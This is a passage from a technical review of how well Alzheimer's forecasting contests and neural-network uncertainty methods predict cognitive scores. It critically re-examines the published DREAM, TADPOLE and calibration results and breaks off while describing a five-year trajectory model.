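In an open contest, the organisers hold back the test outcomes and score every forecast the same way, so entrants can't drop patients who are hard to predict or split the data again after a bad result. Two contests in Alzheimer's research asked for forecasts of cognitive scores. The DREAM challenge in 2014 used the MMSE, and TADPOLE in 2017 used the ADAS-Cog and required an uncertainty interval with each forecast.

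### DREAM: two-year change in the MMSE

*Crowdsourced estimation of cognitive decline and resilience in Alzheimer's disease* (Allen, Amoroso and Anghel, 2016) reports the results of the Alzheimer's Disease Big Data DREAM Challenge. The challenge's main forecasting task was to predict how much a person's MMSE score would change over two years. Teams had four months to train their models on 767 ADNI participants, using age, sex, education, diagnosis, first MMSE score and genetic data. The test patients came from two other American cohorts, the Religious Orders Study and the Memory and Aging Project. Allen and colleagues report 1,175 test patients, but the winning team reports 587.

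Eighteen teams submitted final forecasts for this question. The best forecasts, from the University of Michigan, had a correlation of 0.382 with the observed changes (0.433 when calculated on ranks), and five other methods were statistically tied with them. The Michigan forecasts therefore accounted for about 15% of the variance in the changes. Even a perfect model would fall well short of 100%, because part of each change is measurement noise. In dementia, real differences between patients make up roughly half to three quarters of the variance in yearly change, so the highest possible correlation would be between 0.7 and 0.87. The limit is probably lower for healthy people, who made up 69% of the 587 people in the contest.

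Adding genes other than APOE did not significantly improve any team's forecasts. Teams made one set of forecasts from clinical data alone and another from clinical and genetic data, and *DREAMTools*, a software package for scoring such contests, ranks the teams on both. Halfway through, the leading method used no genetic information except APOE, so the organisers shared it with everyone as a baseline to improve on. Allen and colleagues caution that the sample was too small to rule out other genes that would help, but they doubt that forecasts based on genetic data will be useful in the clinic.

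Correlation is a lenient way to score forecasts. A model that overestimated everyone's decline by five points would get the same correlation as one without that error. A model can also raise its correlation by predicting noise, as the winners' follow-up study seems to show. In *COMPASS*, Zhu, Panwar and colleagues (2016) trained a separate support vector machine (a standard machine-learning method) for each diagnostic group in ADNI. In cross-validation, the correlation was 0.58 for healthy people, 0.31 for people with Alzheimer's disease and 0.09 for those with MCI.

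It is odd that the healthy group came out best, since only 2 of its 152 members lost three or more points. Regression to the mean could explain it. Suppose that nobody's cognition changes, that healthy people's scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, as in ADNI, and that the measurement error is the 1.02 points Feeney and colleagues found. The first score alone would then predict the "change" with a correlation of

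√(1.02² / (2 × 1.1²)) = 0.66

A third of the MCI group lost three or more points, so a useful forecast matters much more for that group. When Zhu and colleagues added summary scores from ADNI's longer tests of memory and executive function, the correlation rose to 0.44 for MCI and 0.69 for Alzheimer's disease. These figures are probably a little too high, since the team appears to have tuned the model on the same patients. They still suggest that better information about a person's current cognition helped the forecast more than genetic data did. The DREAM teams didn't have these scores because the organisers could only use measurements that the cohorts had in common.

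### Adding intervals to the DREAM forecasts

*Enriched Mixtures of Gaussian Process Experts* (Gadd, Wade and Boukouvalas, 2019) later used DREAM's training data to produce intervals, which the contest had not required. A *Gaussian process* forecasts a patient's score from the scores of similar patients, giving the most similar ones the most weight. Its stated variance is larger where there are few similar patients. The paper's model sorted people into clusters, each with its own Gaussian process and noise level. It treated MMSE scores as ordered whole numbers, so no forecast could exceed the maximum of 30.

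The contest's test data were no longer accessible, so Gadd and colleagues randomly split the 767 ADNI participants in half. They used age, sex, education, APOE, diagnosis and first MMSE score to forecast the MMSE score at 24 months.

| Method | Mean absolute error (MMSE points) | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process mixture | 2.11 | 94.8% | 9.0 |
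| DREAM winner's method | 2.15 | none given | none given |
| Linear regression within each diagnosis | 2.21 | 94.5% | 11.1 |
| Another leading DREAM team's method | 2.16 | 86.7% | 8.3 |

The point forecasts are practically equal, but the Gaussian-process mixture's intervals are two points narrower than those from linear regression and have about the right coverage. They are also close to the narrowest one could expect, because even for someone with perfectly stable MCI, an interval around the last score would need to be 7.4 points wide to allow for measurement error.

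The intervals were sensibly narrower for healthy people with a first score of 30 than for people with lower scores or a more severe diagnosis. But the coverage of 94.8% is an average over all these people, and they came from the same cohort as the training data. That makes it a weaker test than the original contest, in which the teams had to forecast for people in other cohorts.

### TADPOLE: forecasts before the outcomes existed

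*TADPOLE Challenge* (Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest to predict outcomes that did not exist yet, unlike DREAM's, which were secret but already existed. Teams had until 15 November 2017 to submit forecasts for ADNI participants whose next visits would take place from January 2018. The visit dates were unknown, so teams made a forecast for every month of the next five years.

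Teams predicted each person's diagnosis (cognitively normal, MCI or Alzheimer's disease), ADAS-Cog13 score, and ventricle volume as a percentage of the volume inside the skull. The ADAS-Cog13 is a 13-part version of the ADAS-Cog test, scored from 0 to 85. Teams also had to give a 50% interval for each ADAS-Cog13 score and ventricle volume. The organisers chose 50% over the usual 95% so that similar numbers of outcomes would fall inside and outside the intervals. But a 50% interval gives no information about unusually fast decline, which families may most want to know about.

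*The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge* (Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2020) compares 92 algorithms from 33 teams. The teams made forecasts for 896 people, and the comparison uses the 219 who had returned with usable data by about April 2019. The paper ranks ADAS-Cog13 and ventricle forecasts by mean absolute error and evaluates their intervals with two other scores.

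The *weighted error score* (WES) gives more weight to forecasts with narrow intervals:

WES = Σ cᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / Σ cᵢ, where cᵢ = 1 / (width of patient i's 50% interval)

Suppose a model misses one patient's score by 2 points with an interval 2 points wide, and another's by 6 points with an interval 6 points wide. The mean absolute error is 4, but the WES is (2/2 + 6/6) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3, because the prediction with the larger error has the wider interval and so gets less weight. Doubling both widths leaves the WES at 3. Only the relative widths affect it, so it doesn't measure whether the intervals are wide enough.

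*Coverage probability accuracy* (CPA) is the distance between the actual coverage and 50%, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible. The published values have no sign, so a CPA of 0.45 could mean a coverage of either 5% or 95%.

Neither score is a proper scoring rule. A team could improve its WES by giving one easy patient an extremely narrow interval, so that errors on the other patients would have almost no effect on the score. Marinescu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but saw no team exploit it. It appears to have accidentally hurt one entry, which had a mean absolute error of 12.9 points on the ADAS-Cog13 but a WES of 69.6.

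### Results by outcome

For diagnosis, the table gives the multiclass area under the curve (MAUC), which measures how well the forecasts separate people with different diagnoses. Guessing gives an MAUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Forecast | Diagnosis (MAUC) | ADAS-Cog13 (mean absolute error, points) | Ventricles (mean absolute error, % of skull volume) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team entry for that outcome | 0.931 | 4.70 | 0.41 |
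| Mean of all forecasts | 0.920 | 3.75 | 0.48 |
| Median of all forecasts | 0.925 | 5.12 | 0.38 |
| Simple model using age | 0.846 | 4.19 | 0.56 |
| Simple model using age and APOE | 0.822 | 4.75 | 0.57 |
| Last observed value | 0.774 | 7.05 | 0.63 |
| Best random forecast | 0.800 | 4.52 | 0.46 |

The best teams clearly beat all the simple models on diagnosis and ventricle volume. The diagnosis result is less impressive than it looks, because only 18 of the 219 people had moved to a worse diagnosis. On balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnosis equal weight, repeating each person's last diagnosis scored 0.79 and the best team scored 0.85.

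On the ADAS-Cog13, no team beat the best random forecast. The organisers had made dozens of random forecasts by adding noise to each person's last score, to see how well a lucky guess could do. Only the mean of all forecasts and a simple *mixed-effects* model using age did significantly better than the best of these. The model fits an average trend with age and adjusts it to each person's own scores. But the organisers found this version only while evaluating the results. The version they had given the teams beforehand also used APOE and had an error of 4.75, so no single method fixed before the deadline beat the best random forecast.

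This guess contained more information than it seems to. The paper describes the noise in two ways, and in one of them it adds a random 0 to 7 points, which can only make the score worse. That version fits the results better, since noise centred on zero could hardly have cut the error from 7.05 to 4.52. It also implies that most people scored several points worse than at their last test, a surprisingly large shift when so few had a new diagnosis. The sites may have changed how they gave or recorded the test, although this is speculation. Nearly 40 team entries did better than repeating the last score, so the teams had predicted some of the shift.

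The same shift might explain why the mean forecast did well. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that some methods forecast too high and others too low, so averaging cancelled their errors. But that should have helped the median forecast too, and its error was 5.12. A few entries had average errors of 10 to 28 points. If these overestimated decline, they would have pulled the mean in the right direction, and its success would be partly luck.

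### The intervals

Coverage was poor for most ADAS-Cog13 entries. Frog, the Genentech team that won overall, had a CPA of 0.44, so its 50% intervals contained about either 6% or 94% of the scores. The team VikingAI had one of the few good results, a CPA of 0.02. Its Bayesian model derived intervals from a probability distribution over future scores. The mean of all the submitted intervals had a CPA of 0.00.

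Some teams seem to have calculated the wrong kind of interval. EMC-EB, for example, retrained its model on 100 random resamples of the training data and used the spread of the forecasts to set its intervals. This captures epistemic uncertainty about the model but leaves out the variation between patients with the same inputs, so the intervals are too narrow. The team's CPA was 0.50, which almost certainly means that none of the scores fell inside its intervals.

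Accurate forecasts and good coverage did not go together. The team with the lowest error for ventricle volume had a CPA of 0.43, while the team with the best CPA, 0.01, had more than twice the error. The official ranking did not count the intervals, so teams had little reason to work on them. Several teams used the same interval width for everyone.

A Gaussian process did not guarantee good forecasts either. The team Billabong used one to estimate how fast each measurement changes at each stage of the disease, and placed each person on the resulting curve. Its better version had an average error of 9.2 points on the ADAS-Cog13 and a CPA of 0.29. Its intervals came from uncertainty in the curve, which is again different from uncertainty about a person.

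### Why cognition was harder to forecast than brain volume

Marinescu and colleagues doubt that test scores were hard to forecast mainly because their link to the brain is complicated, since diagnosis has an equally complicated link and was easier to forecast. They point to practice effects, differences in how examiners give the test, and the short follow-up. That seems right, because if the 13-part test is about as noisy as the ADAS-Cog in the MCI trial described earlier, even a perfect forecast would miss by about 2 points on average, and many people decline by less than that in little more than a year. An MRI scan does not depend on whether the person slept badly, and ADNI's standard procedures remove some of the differences between scanners.

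The link between the brain and cognitive scores probably matters too. Teams in DREAM also estimated people's current MMSE scores from MRI scans, and the best correlation was 0.57 in 182 people from a European cohort. Since estimates of current scores from scans were this weak, estimates of next year's scores are unlikely to be much better.

Marinescu and colleagues go further and question the use of cognitive scores as the main outcome in drug trials. Their doubt doesn't follow from the contest results, because a trial compares the averages of large groups, in which much of the individual noise cancels out.

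### Prospective tests and held-out data

A test is *prospective* if researchers fix their forecasts before the outcomes exist. In the more common *retrospective* test, they test forecasts on a set-aside part of an existing dataset. A well-run retrospective test can be fair, but readers have to trust that nobody leaked information, chose the patients to suit the model or reported only the best of many attempts. So many groups have used ADNI that even a careful team may choose methods because they worked on the same patients in earlier papers. A prospective test prevents all of these problems.

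A prospective test also includes changes in the data over time. TADPOLE's test participants averaged 78 to 82 years old, depending on diagnosis, compared with 73 to 75 in the training data. A random split would have hidden this difference and any shift in ADAS-Cog13 scores.

Comparing retrospective results with contest results can be misleading, as *Personalized Gaussian Processes* (Utsumi, Rudovic and colleagues, 2018) illustrates. The study combined two Gaussian processes, one trained on other people's data and adapted to the patient, and one trained on the patient's own visits. On TADPOLE data, the average error over the next 6 to 24 months was 3.92 points, lower than any TADPOLE team's. But the study tested the model retrospectively, by cross-validation, on only 100 people, each with more than ten visits.

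Its uncertainty estimates also have two clear faults. The adapted model gives the same variance to forecasts for 6 and 24 months ahead. The formula for combining the two models also treats their errors as independent, although both models forecast the same noisy score. If the two variances are equal, the combined variance is half of either one. Utsumi and colleagues report a WES of 3.88 but no coverage, and the WES would not show whether every interval was too narrow.

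TADPOLE also had limits. It tested forecasts only for people who returned for follow-up, and they came from the same cohort as the training data, whereas DREAM tested its models on new cohorts. A stronger test would combine the two designs by fixing forecasts in advance for patients at clinics that had contributed no training data.

The published TADPOLE results cover little more than the first year of the five-year forecasts. Marinescu and colleagues planned to repeat the evaluation with data collected after April 2019, and thought cognitive scores might become easier to forecast as people declined further. The original forecasts would still be prospective, but new entries would not be, at least for the visits already scored, because the organisers have released those outcomes.

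Later projects with similar aims have not always tested forecasts this way. *An Overview of the ADReSS-M Signal Processing Grand Challenge* describes a contest to estimate MMSE scores from speech recordings, with no forecasting. *Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins* (2025) forecasts MMSE, CDR-SB and ADAS-Cog scores over 24 months, but for 1,140 patients whose outcomes were already in the ADNI database.

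## Four ways to attach uncertainty to a neural network

An ordinary neural network turns a patient's measurements into a single forecast, with no indication of how wrong it might be. Several methods add an interval around that forecast. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still lists Bayesian networks, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles among the main families. Mobeirek and Mao compared four methods on the same MMSE forecasts. Their study is small, but they published enough numbers to check their conclusions.

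They used the ADNI data prepared for TADPOLE, and kept the 512 people who had MMSE scores at five consecutive yearly visits. The network received fifteen measurements from the first visit:

- the volumes of six brain regions, divided by the volume inside the skull
- age, sex and years of education
- APOE ε4 status
- amyloid and tau levels
- scores on the MMSE and on two versions of the ADAS-Cog

They describe 0 as the worst score on all three tests. That is wrong for the ADAS-Cog, but a network can learn from the data which end of the scale is worse. They filled gaps in the measurements by imputation, which can itself cause problems. The network had one hidden layer and four outputs, for the MMSE score one, two, three and four years later. They kept it this small because two of the methods require a lot of computation on larger networks.

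### Uncertain weights and noisy scores

A network's *weights* are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs at each step. Normal training produces one set of weights, w. A *Bayesian* neural network has a probability distribution over possible weights instead, which follows from the training data D by Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The *prior*, p(w), describes which weights are plausible before training, and the *posterior*, p(w | D), describes which remain plausible afterwards. The forecast for a patient with inputs x averages over the posterior:

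p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a neural network. Researchers instead draw many sets of weights, make a forecast f(x, w) with each, and combine the results. The variance of the combined forecast has two parts:

total variance = average of σ²(x, w) + variance of f(x, w)

The uncertainty in a forecast has two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the noise, or how much scores vary among patients with the same inputs. Epistemic uncertainty is reflected in how much predictions differ between sets of weights. The four methods differ mainly in how they obtain these sets, and so in how they estimate epistemic uncertainty. The researcher has to model the noise and add it to this estimate, which is easy to forget.

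The choice of prior also matters. Mobeirek and Mao used the prior from *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019), which gives each weight a mean of zero and a variance that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. A variance of 1 for every weight is more common, but in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, it implies predictions with a standard deviation of about 1,000 before training, on data with a standard deviation of 1.

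### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training data. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), the units keep switching off at random during forecasting as well. The same patient goes through the network T times and gets T slightly different forecasts, ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. Their average is the point forecast, and the variance is

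Var(y) = 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σ ŷₜ)²

The last two terms are the spread of the T forecasts. The first is the noise, which is the same for every patient and comes from the training settings:

τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, l is a constant that sets the width of the prior, N is the number of training examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Gal and Ghahramani proved that this procedure approximates a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process. The procedure is popular because it works on any network already trained with dropout.

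A weakness of dropout is that ten times as much training data could leave the spread of its forecasts unchanged. In an invented example, a forecast consists of 20 points plus contributions of 4, 3 and −1 from three hidden units, each of which is off 10% of the time. The variance of the forecasts is (4² + 3² + 1²) × 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.34, a standard deviation of 1.5 points. At a dropout rate of 20%, the standard deviation would be 2.0 points. The calculation does not use the number of similar patients in the training data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) raises the related objection that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data, which an untuned dropout rate does not.

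Foong and colleagues proved a more specific limit for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. If dropout doesn't affect the inputs themselves, the variance of the forecasts is

Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b)

where aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i, wᵢ is that unit's output weight and b is a constant added at the end. Each term is flat and then curves upwards, so the sum is convex, and between any two points it can't rise above the higher of the two ends. A model that is confident about healthy people and about people with dementia must then also be confident about someone halfway between them, however few such people it has seen. Mobeirek and Mao's network has one hidden layer, so this limit applies if they used ReLU units and did not drop inputs. They do not specify either.

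Foong and colleagues proved that a second hidden layer removes the limit by letting the network represent any pattern of variance, but in their experiments training often failed to find the right pattern. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained networks with two hidden layers on artificial data with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network gave wider intervals in the gap, whereas the dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. Combining several dropout networks with different starting weights helped.

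### Variational inference

*Variational inference* replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q. Usually each weight gets its own normal distribution, independent of all the others. Training adjusts the mean and standard deviation of each weight to maximise

Σ E_q[log p(yₙ | xₙ, w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term is higher when the weights fit the training patients' data better. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. Maximising the whole expression also brings q as close as possible to the true posterior by the same measure. To forecast, one repeatedly draws weights from q and runs the network.

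The main problem is the independence assumption, because weights are strongly correlated in real posteriors. Suppose two inputs are standardised scores on similar tests, with higher scores being better on both. Most patients do about equally well on both, so the data determine the sum of the two weights much more precisely than their difference. If each weight has a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, the best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

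| Patient | True variance of forecast | With independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average on both tests | 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 0.38 |
| One above on the first test, one below on the second | 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8 | 0.38 |

The approximation overstates the uncertainty for the ordinary patient and understates it tenfold for the unusual one, whom a doctor would most want a warning about. Foong and colleagues proved a limit for this method too. In a network with one hidden layer, the variance at certain points between two patients can't exceed the sum of the variances at those two patients.

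### Markov chain Monte Carlo

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) doesn't assume a shape for the posterior. It moves through the possible weights at random, following rules that make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Mobeirek and Mao used a version called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Fruehwirt, Cobb and colleagues (2018) had already applied to MMSE scores in *Bayesian deep neural networks for low-cost neurophysiological markers of Alzheimer's disease severity*. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where more probable weights lie lower. The ball's total energy is

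H(w, r) = E(w) + K(r), with E(w) = −log p(w | D) + constant

where r is a momentum and K is the kinetic energy. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, simulates its path for a while and then accepts the new position with probability min(1, e^(H_old − H_new)), which corrects for errors in the simulation. It repeats this many times and discards the early positions.

With enough steps, the accepted weights are draws from the true posterior. But nobody knows in advance how many steps are enough, and each one requires a pass through the whole training set. Foong and colleagues used the method as a reference for judging the other approximations. On data in two clusters, its variance was much larger between the clusters than near them, while the variance from dropout and variational inference was as low between the clusters as inside them. Even with perfect samples from the posterior, the intervals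 will be wrong if the prior is too wide or the assumed noise is wrong.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks, each of which outputs a forecast μₘ and a noise variance σₘ². With M networks, the combined forecast and variance are

μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ
σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*²

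The combined variance equals the average noise plus the disagreement between the networks. (Some researchers train each network on a random resample of the patients instead. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made the results worse, since a resample contains only about 63% of the original cases.)

Mobeirek and Mao trained their networks to minimise squared error, so the networks did not output a variance σₘ². Suppose five such networks forecast scores of 25.0, 25.4, 26.0, 26.2 and 26.9 for a patient. The average is 25.9 and the variance is 0.43, which gives a 90% interval of ±1.1 points. If the networks had also predicted a variance of 2.6 around each forecast, the total variance would be 3.0 and the interval would be ±2.9 points.

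### The results

The table gives the results that Mobeirek and Mao report, averaged over the four years.

| Method | Coverage | Miscalibration area | Variance | RMSE (MMSE points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC | 99.01% | 0.16 | 6.409 | 1.614 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.49% | 0.12 | 1.390 | 1.673 |
| Variational inference | 49.01% | 0.30 | 0.295 | 1.693 |
| Ensemble | 28.43% | 0.35 | 0.411 | 1.756 |
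| Ordinary network | none | none | none | 1.679 |

The point forecasts are nearly equal, and suspiciously good. Measurement error alone would give a perfect forecast an RMSE of about 1.3 points in people with MCI. The Gaussian-process mixture of Gadd and colleagues had a mean absolute error of 2.1 points at 24 months in ADNI, so its RMSE was at least that large. A network with one hidden layer is unlikely to be much more accurate over four years. More likely, people who attended five yearly visits in a row had unusually stable scores, or the imputation leaked information about later visits.

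Mobeirek and Mao conclude that dropout and MCMC are "well-calibrated". To test this, one has to know the intended level of the intervals, and they do not plainly state it for the coverage column. Their definition of calibration uses a 90% interval as its example. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and every patient has the same variance σ², the coverage of a 90% interval should be

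coverage = 2Φ(1.645 σ / RMSE) − 1

For dropout, σ is √1.390 = 1.18, so a 90% interval extends 1.94 points either side of the forecast. That is 1.16 times the RMSE, which gives 75% coverage, almost exactly the reported figure. A 95% interval would give 83%, so the column probably shows the coverage of 90% intervals.

The same assumptions give the miscalibration area and the expected CRPS (the scoring rule in MMSE points, where lower is better):

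area = |½ − (2/π) arctan(σ / RMSE)|
CRPS = √(2/π) √(σ² + RMSE²) − σ/√π

| Method | 90% interval | Coverage, calculated | Coverage, reported | Area, calculated | Area, reported | CRPS, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | ±1.9 | 75% | 75% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Variational inference | ±0.9 | 40% | 49% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.11 |
| MCMC | ±4.2 | 99% | 99% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
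| Ensemble | ±1.1 | 45% | 28% | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.13 |

The calculated areas are close to the reported ones, which suggests that Mobeirek and Mao computed an area rather than the sum of squared gaps in their formula. The match is worst for the ensemble, possibly because they took its intervals from the percentiles of a few forecasts, which would make the intervals narrower than the variance implies.

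Neither dropout nor MCMC is well calibrated by these numbers. The dropout intervals miss a quarter of the scores when they should miss a tenth. The MCMC intervals miss only 1% and are 8.3 points wide, when about 5.3 would have been enough. Mobeirek and Mao describe dropout as overconfident and MCMC as not very confident, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. The results do support the claim that both methods had better intervals than the other two. Mobeirek and Mao also call dropout the best method overall, but it ties with MCMC on the calculated CRPS, and a family making plans would probably be safer with intervals that are too wide.

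The variational and ensemble intervals look too narrow even before they are compared with outcomes. Their standard deviations are 0.54 and 0.64 points, but a healthy person's score varies between sittings with a standard deviation of about 1.0. These intervals almost certainly leave out the noise in individual scores. Adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points to either method would have made its average variance consistent with its errors. The MCMC intervals may already include noise, because the software for such models can simulate individual scores, noise included, as well as forecasts. If so, the table mostly compares intervals with and without noise, and is little help in judging which method best approximates the posterior.

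### What 51 patients can show

Mobeirek and Mao do not state the number of test patients, and they give the split between training, validation and test data as "90/10/10", which adds up to 110%. There may have been 51 test patients, about 10% of 512, because the coverage figures match 154, 100, 202 and 58 out of 204 forecasts, and 204 is the smallest total that matches them with four forecasts per patient.

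If all 204 forecasts were independent, the standard error of the coverage for a perfectly calibrated method would be

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 204) = 2.1 percentage points

and its observed coverage would usually fall between 86% and 94%. But a patient who scores below the interval in the second year will probably do so again in the third. In the extreme case where a patient's four forecasts all succeed or fail together, there are only 51 independent results. The standard error is then 4.2 points, and the range is 82% to 98%. The truth lies somewhere between these cases. Dropout's 75% is well outside both ranges, and MCMC's 99% is outside the first and just outside the second. So chance is an unlikely explanation for dropout's low coverage, and a weak one for MCMC's high coverage.

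Chance could easily explain how the methods rank on point forecasts. The best and worst RMSEs differ by 0.14 points, and each method's RMSE has a standard error between about 0.08 and 0.17 points. Comparing the methods' errors patient by patient would be a more sensitive test, but Mobeirek and Mao do not report this comparison.

A sample of 51 patients is also too small to show which groups the intervals fail for. If ten of the patients had dementia, the coverage for that group would have a standard error of 9.5 points even if the method were perfectly calibrated. The study doesn't report coverage by diagnosis or by year, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the average and go unnoticed.

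### Training on likelihood instead of squared error

The ensemble was the most overconfident method, which Mobeirek and Mao attribute to squared-error training. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the average score of patients with the same inputs. All the networks are trained towards that average, so with more data the spread between their predictions shrinks towards zero. Patients' scores still vary around the average, and the spread does not capture this variation.

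Lakshminarayanan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a standard dataset of songs and their release years, where the 80% intervals from five networks trained on squared error contained only 20% of the outcomes. They instead have each network output a variance σ² as well as a forecast, and train it with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. For patients with the same inputs whose squared errors average s², this loss is lowest at σ² = s². The network therefore learns the size of the noise, which can differ between patients.

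Training on likelihood matters more than the number of networks. On a dataset of protein measurements, five networks trained on squared error had an average negative log-likelihood of 41. A single network trained on likelihood scored 2.87, and five of them scored 2.83. Point forecasts sometimes got a little worse. On a dataset about energy use, for example, the RMSE rose from 1.6 to 2.1.

If a network trained by likelihood overfits, it makes small errors on its training patients and so learns too small a variance. This is a real danger with about 400 patients. The loss also assumes a bell curve, which fits scores near 30 poorly. Mobeirek and Mao list likelihood-trained ensembles as future work.

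### Earlier attempts with EEG and speech

In 2018, Fruehwirt and colleagues estimated current MMSE scores from EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp) of 188 patients with probable or possible Alzheimer's disease at four Austrian memory clinics. They reduced 820 EEG measures to five summary variables and compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with dropout and an ordinary network. Mobeirek and Mao are generous in crediting them with the first probabilistic model of Alzheimer's progression, because the study estimated current scores and the TADPOLE teams had submitted intervals for future ADAS-Cog scores the year before.

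The mean squared errors were 12.2 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 16.7 for dropout and 33.7 for the ordinary network. The patients' scores had a standard deviation of 3.70, so predicting the average score for every patient would have had a mean squared error of about 13.7. Only Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had a lower error than that, by about 1.5.

The uncertainty estimates were far worse. Fruehwirt and colleagues divided each squared error by the stated variance and averaged the results, which should give about 1. They got 124 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 948 for dropout. If the variances were similar across patients and the errors followed a bell curve, 90% intervals would have contained about 12% and 4% of the scores. They attribute dropout's figure to a known weakness of variational methods, which tend to concentrate on one peak of the posterior. This can't explain the 124, since Hamiltonian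 Monte Carlo doesn't have that weakness. Leaving the noise out of the stated variances could explain both figures.

Sarawgi, Zulfikar and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Modal Ensembling for Severity Prediction of Alzheimer's Dementia*, trained their networks by maximizing likelihood. They estimated current MMSE scores from speech, using 108 people for training and 48 for testing. One network processed pauses and other disfluencies, another the sound of the voice, and a third the pattern of turns between the person and the interviewer. They trained the networks one after another, giving more weight to people about whom the previous network was uncertain. The final estimate gave more weight to the more certain networks.

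Its RMSE averaged 4.96 points over five runs, compared with 5.17 for an ensemble that ignored uncertainty. The runs varied by about half a point, so this difference is weak evidence of an improvement. Sarawgi and colleagues also compared their best run, at 3.93 points, with other teams' results, and they ordered the three networks by their performance on the test set. Both choices make the method look better. Sarawgi and colleagues argue that the ensemble is more reliable because its stated uncertainty fell, but lower uncertainty is only an improvement if the intervals still contain the right share of scores. They report no coverage or calibration.

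### Recent evidence

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared all four methods on a cognitive score. The closest is *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication* (Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil, 2025), which combines likelihood training with Monte Carlo dropout, so its intervals include both parts of the variance. Moayedikia and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's scores on the CDR-SB, the 18-point rating of impairment in daily life. They then trained a network to predict the curve's starting level, slope and acceleration from spinal-fluid markers and demographic data.

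| Part of the curve | R² | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level (CDR-SB points) | 0.392 | 97.96% | 4.57 |
| Slope (points per year) | 0.056 | 94.56% | 2.98 |
| Acceleration | −0.024 | 98.30% | 1.05 |

The coverage is much better than in the earlier studies, and the test set of 294 people is large enough to take the result seriously. For the starting level, coverage is also higher than the average interval width would suggest. If everyone had an interval of that width, an RMSE of 1.91 would imply coverage of only about 77%. The network may have given narrow intervals to healthy people and wide ones to people with dementia, which likelihood training makes possible.

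But the slope forecasts carry almost no information about individuals. Moayedikia and colleagues illustrate the intended use with a patient whose predicted decline is 0.5 points a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.8. The average interval is five times as wide, and for this patient would run from about −1.0 to 2.0. The intervals also apply to fitted curves, which smooth out the noise, so an interval for the next actual CDR-SB rating would have to be wider. The analysis also left out people whose curves were too uncertain.

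The best method varies between studies in other fields. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) tested 90% intervals on seven time-series datasets. The average distance from 90% coverage was 3.3 percentage points for a variational method, 4.9 for dropout and 6.1 for ensembles, whereas Mobeirek and Mao found that dropout beat variational inference. For 70% intervals, dropout came closest to 70% coverage. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026), ensembles of dropout networks had the best average rank for their intervals across 22 molecular datasets. Their lead over plain dropout, the other four kinds of ensemble and LightGBM (a method based on decision trees) was not statistically significant.

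## A model that generates five-year trajectories

Moayedikia and colleagues predicted one smooth curve for each patient. Hariharan and colleagues instead simulated each patient's next five years 200 times, in six-month steps. Each step includes a diagnosis, the CDR-SB score, the volume of the hippocampus, and the orientation score from the MMSE.

The orientation questions, on the date and the place, are worth up to 10 of the MMSE's 30 points. The model does not forecast the total score, so its results are not comparable with the MMSE forecasts of Mobeirek and Mao or of Gadd and colleagues. Most healthy people answer all the orientation questions correctly, so this score is even less sensitive to early decline than the total. The model uses word recall, which tends to decline earlier in Alzheimer's disease, as an input but does not forecast it.

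The data came from 2,039 ADNI participants with at least three visits. Hariharan and colleagues split the data by person, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, so nobody's visits appear in two sets. But they filled gaps in each record with the same person's values from earlier or later visits. The value for a missing brain scan could come from a scan made after the forecast date, and they do not report how often this happened.

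### Summarising the past visits

The model's *encoder* turns a patient's history of up to 20 visits into 64 numbers. Each visit includes brain measurements, four MMSE subscores, two versions of the ADAS-Cog, CDR ratings and the current diagnosis. The encoder also uses sex, education and two variants of the APOE gene, but no amyloid or tau.

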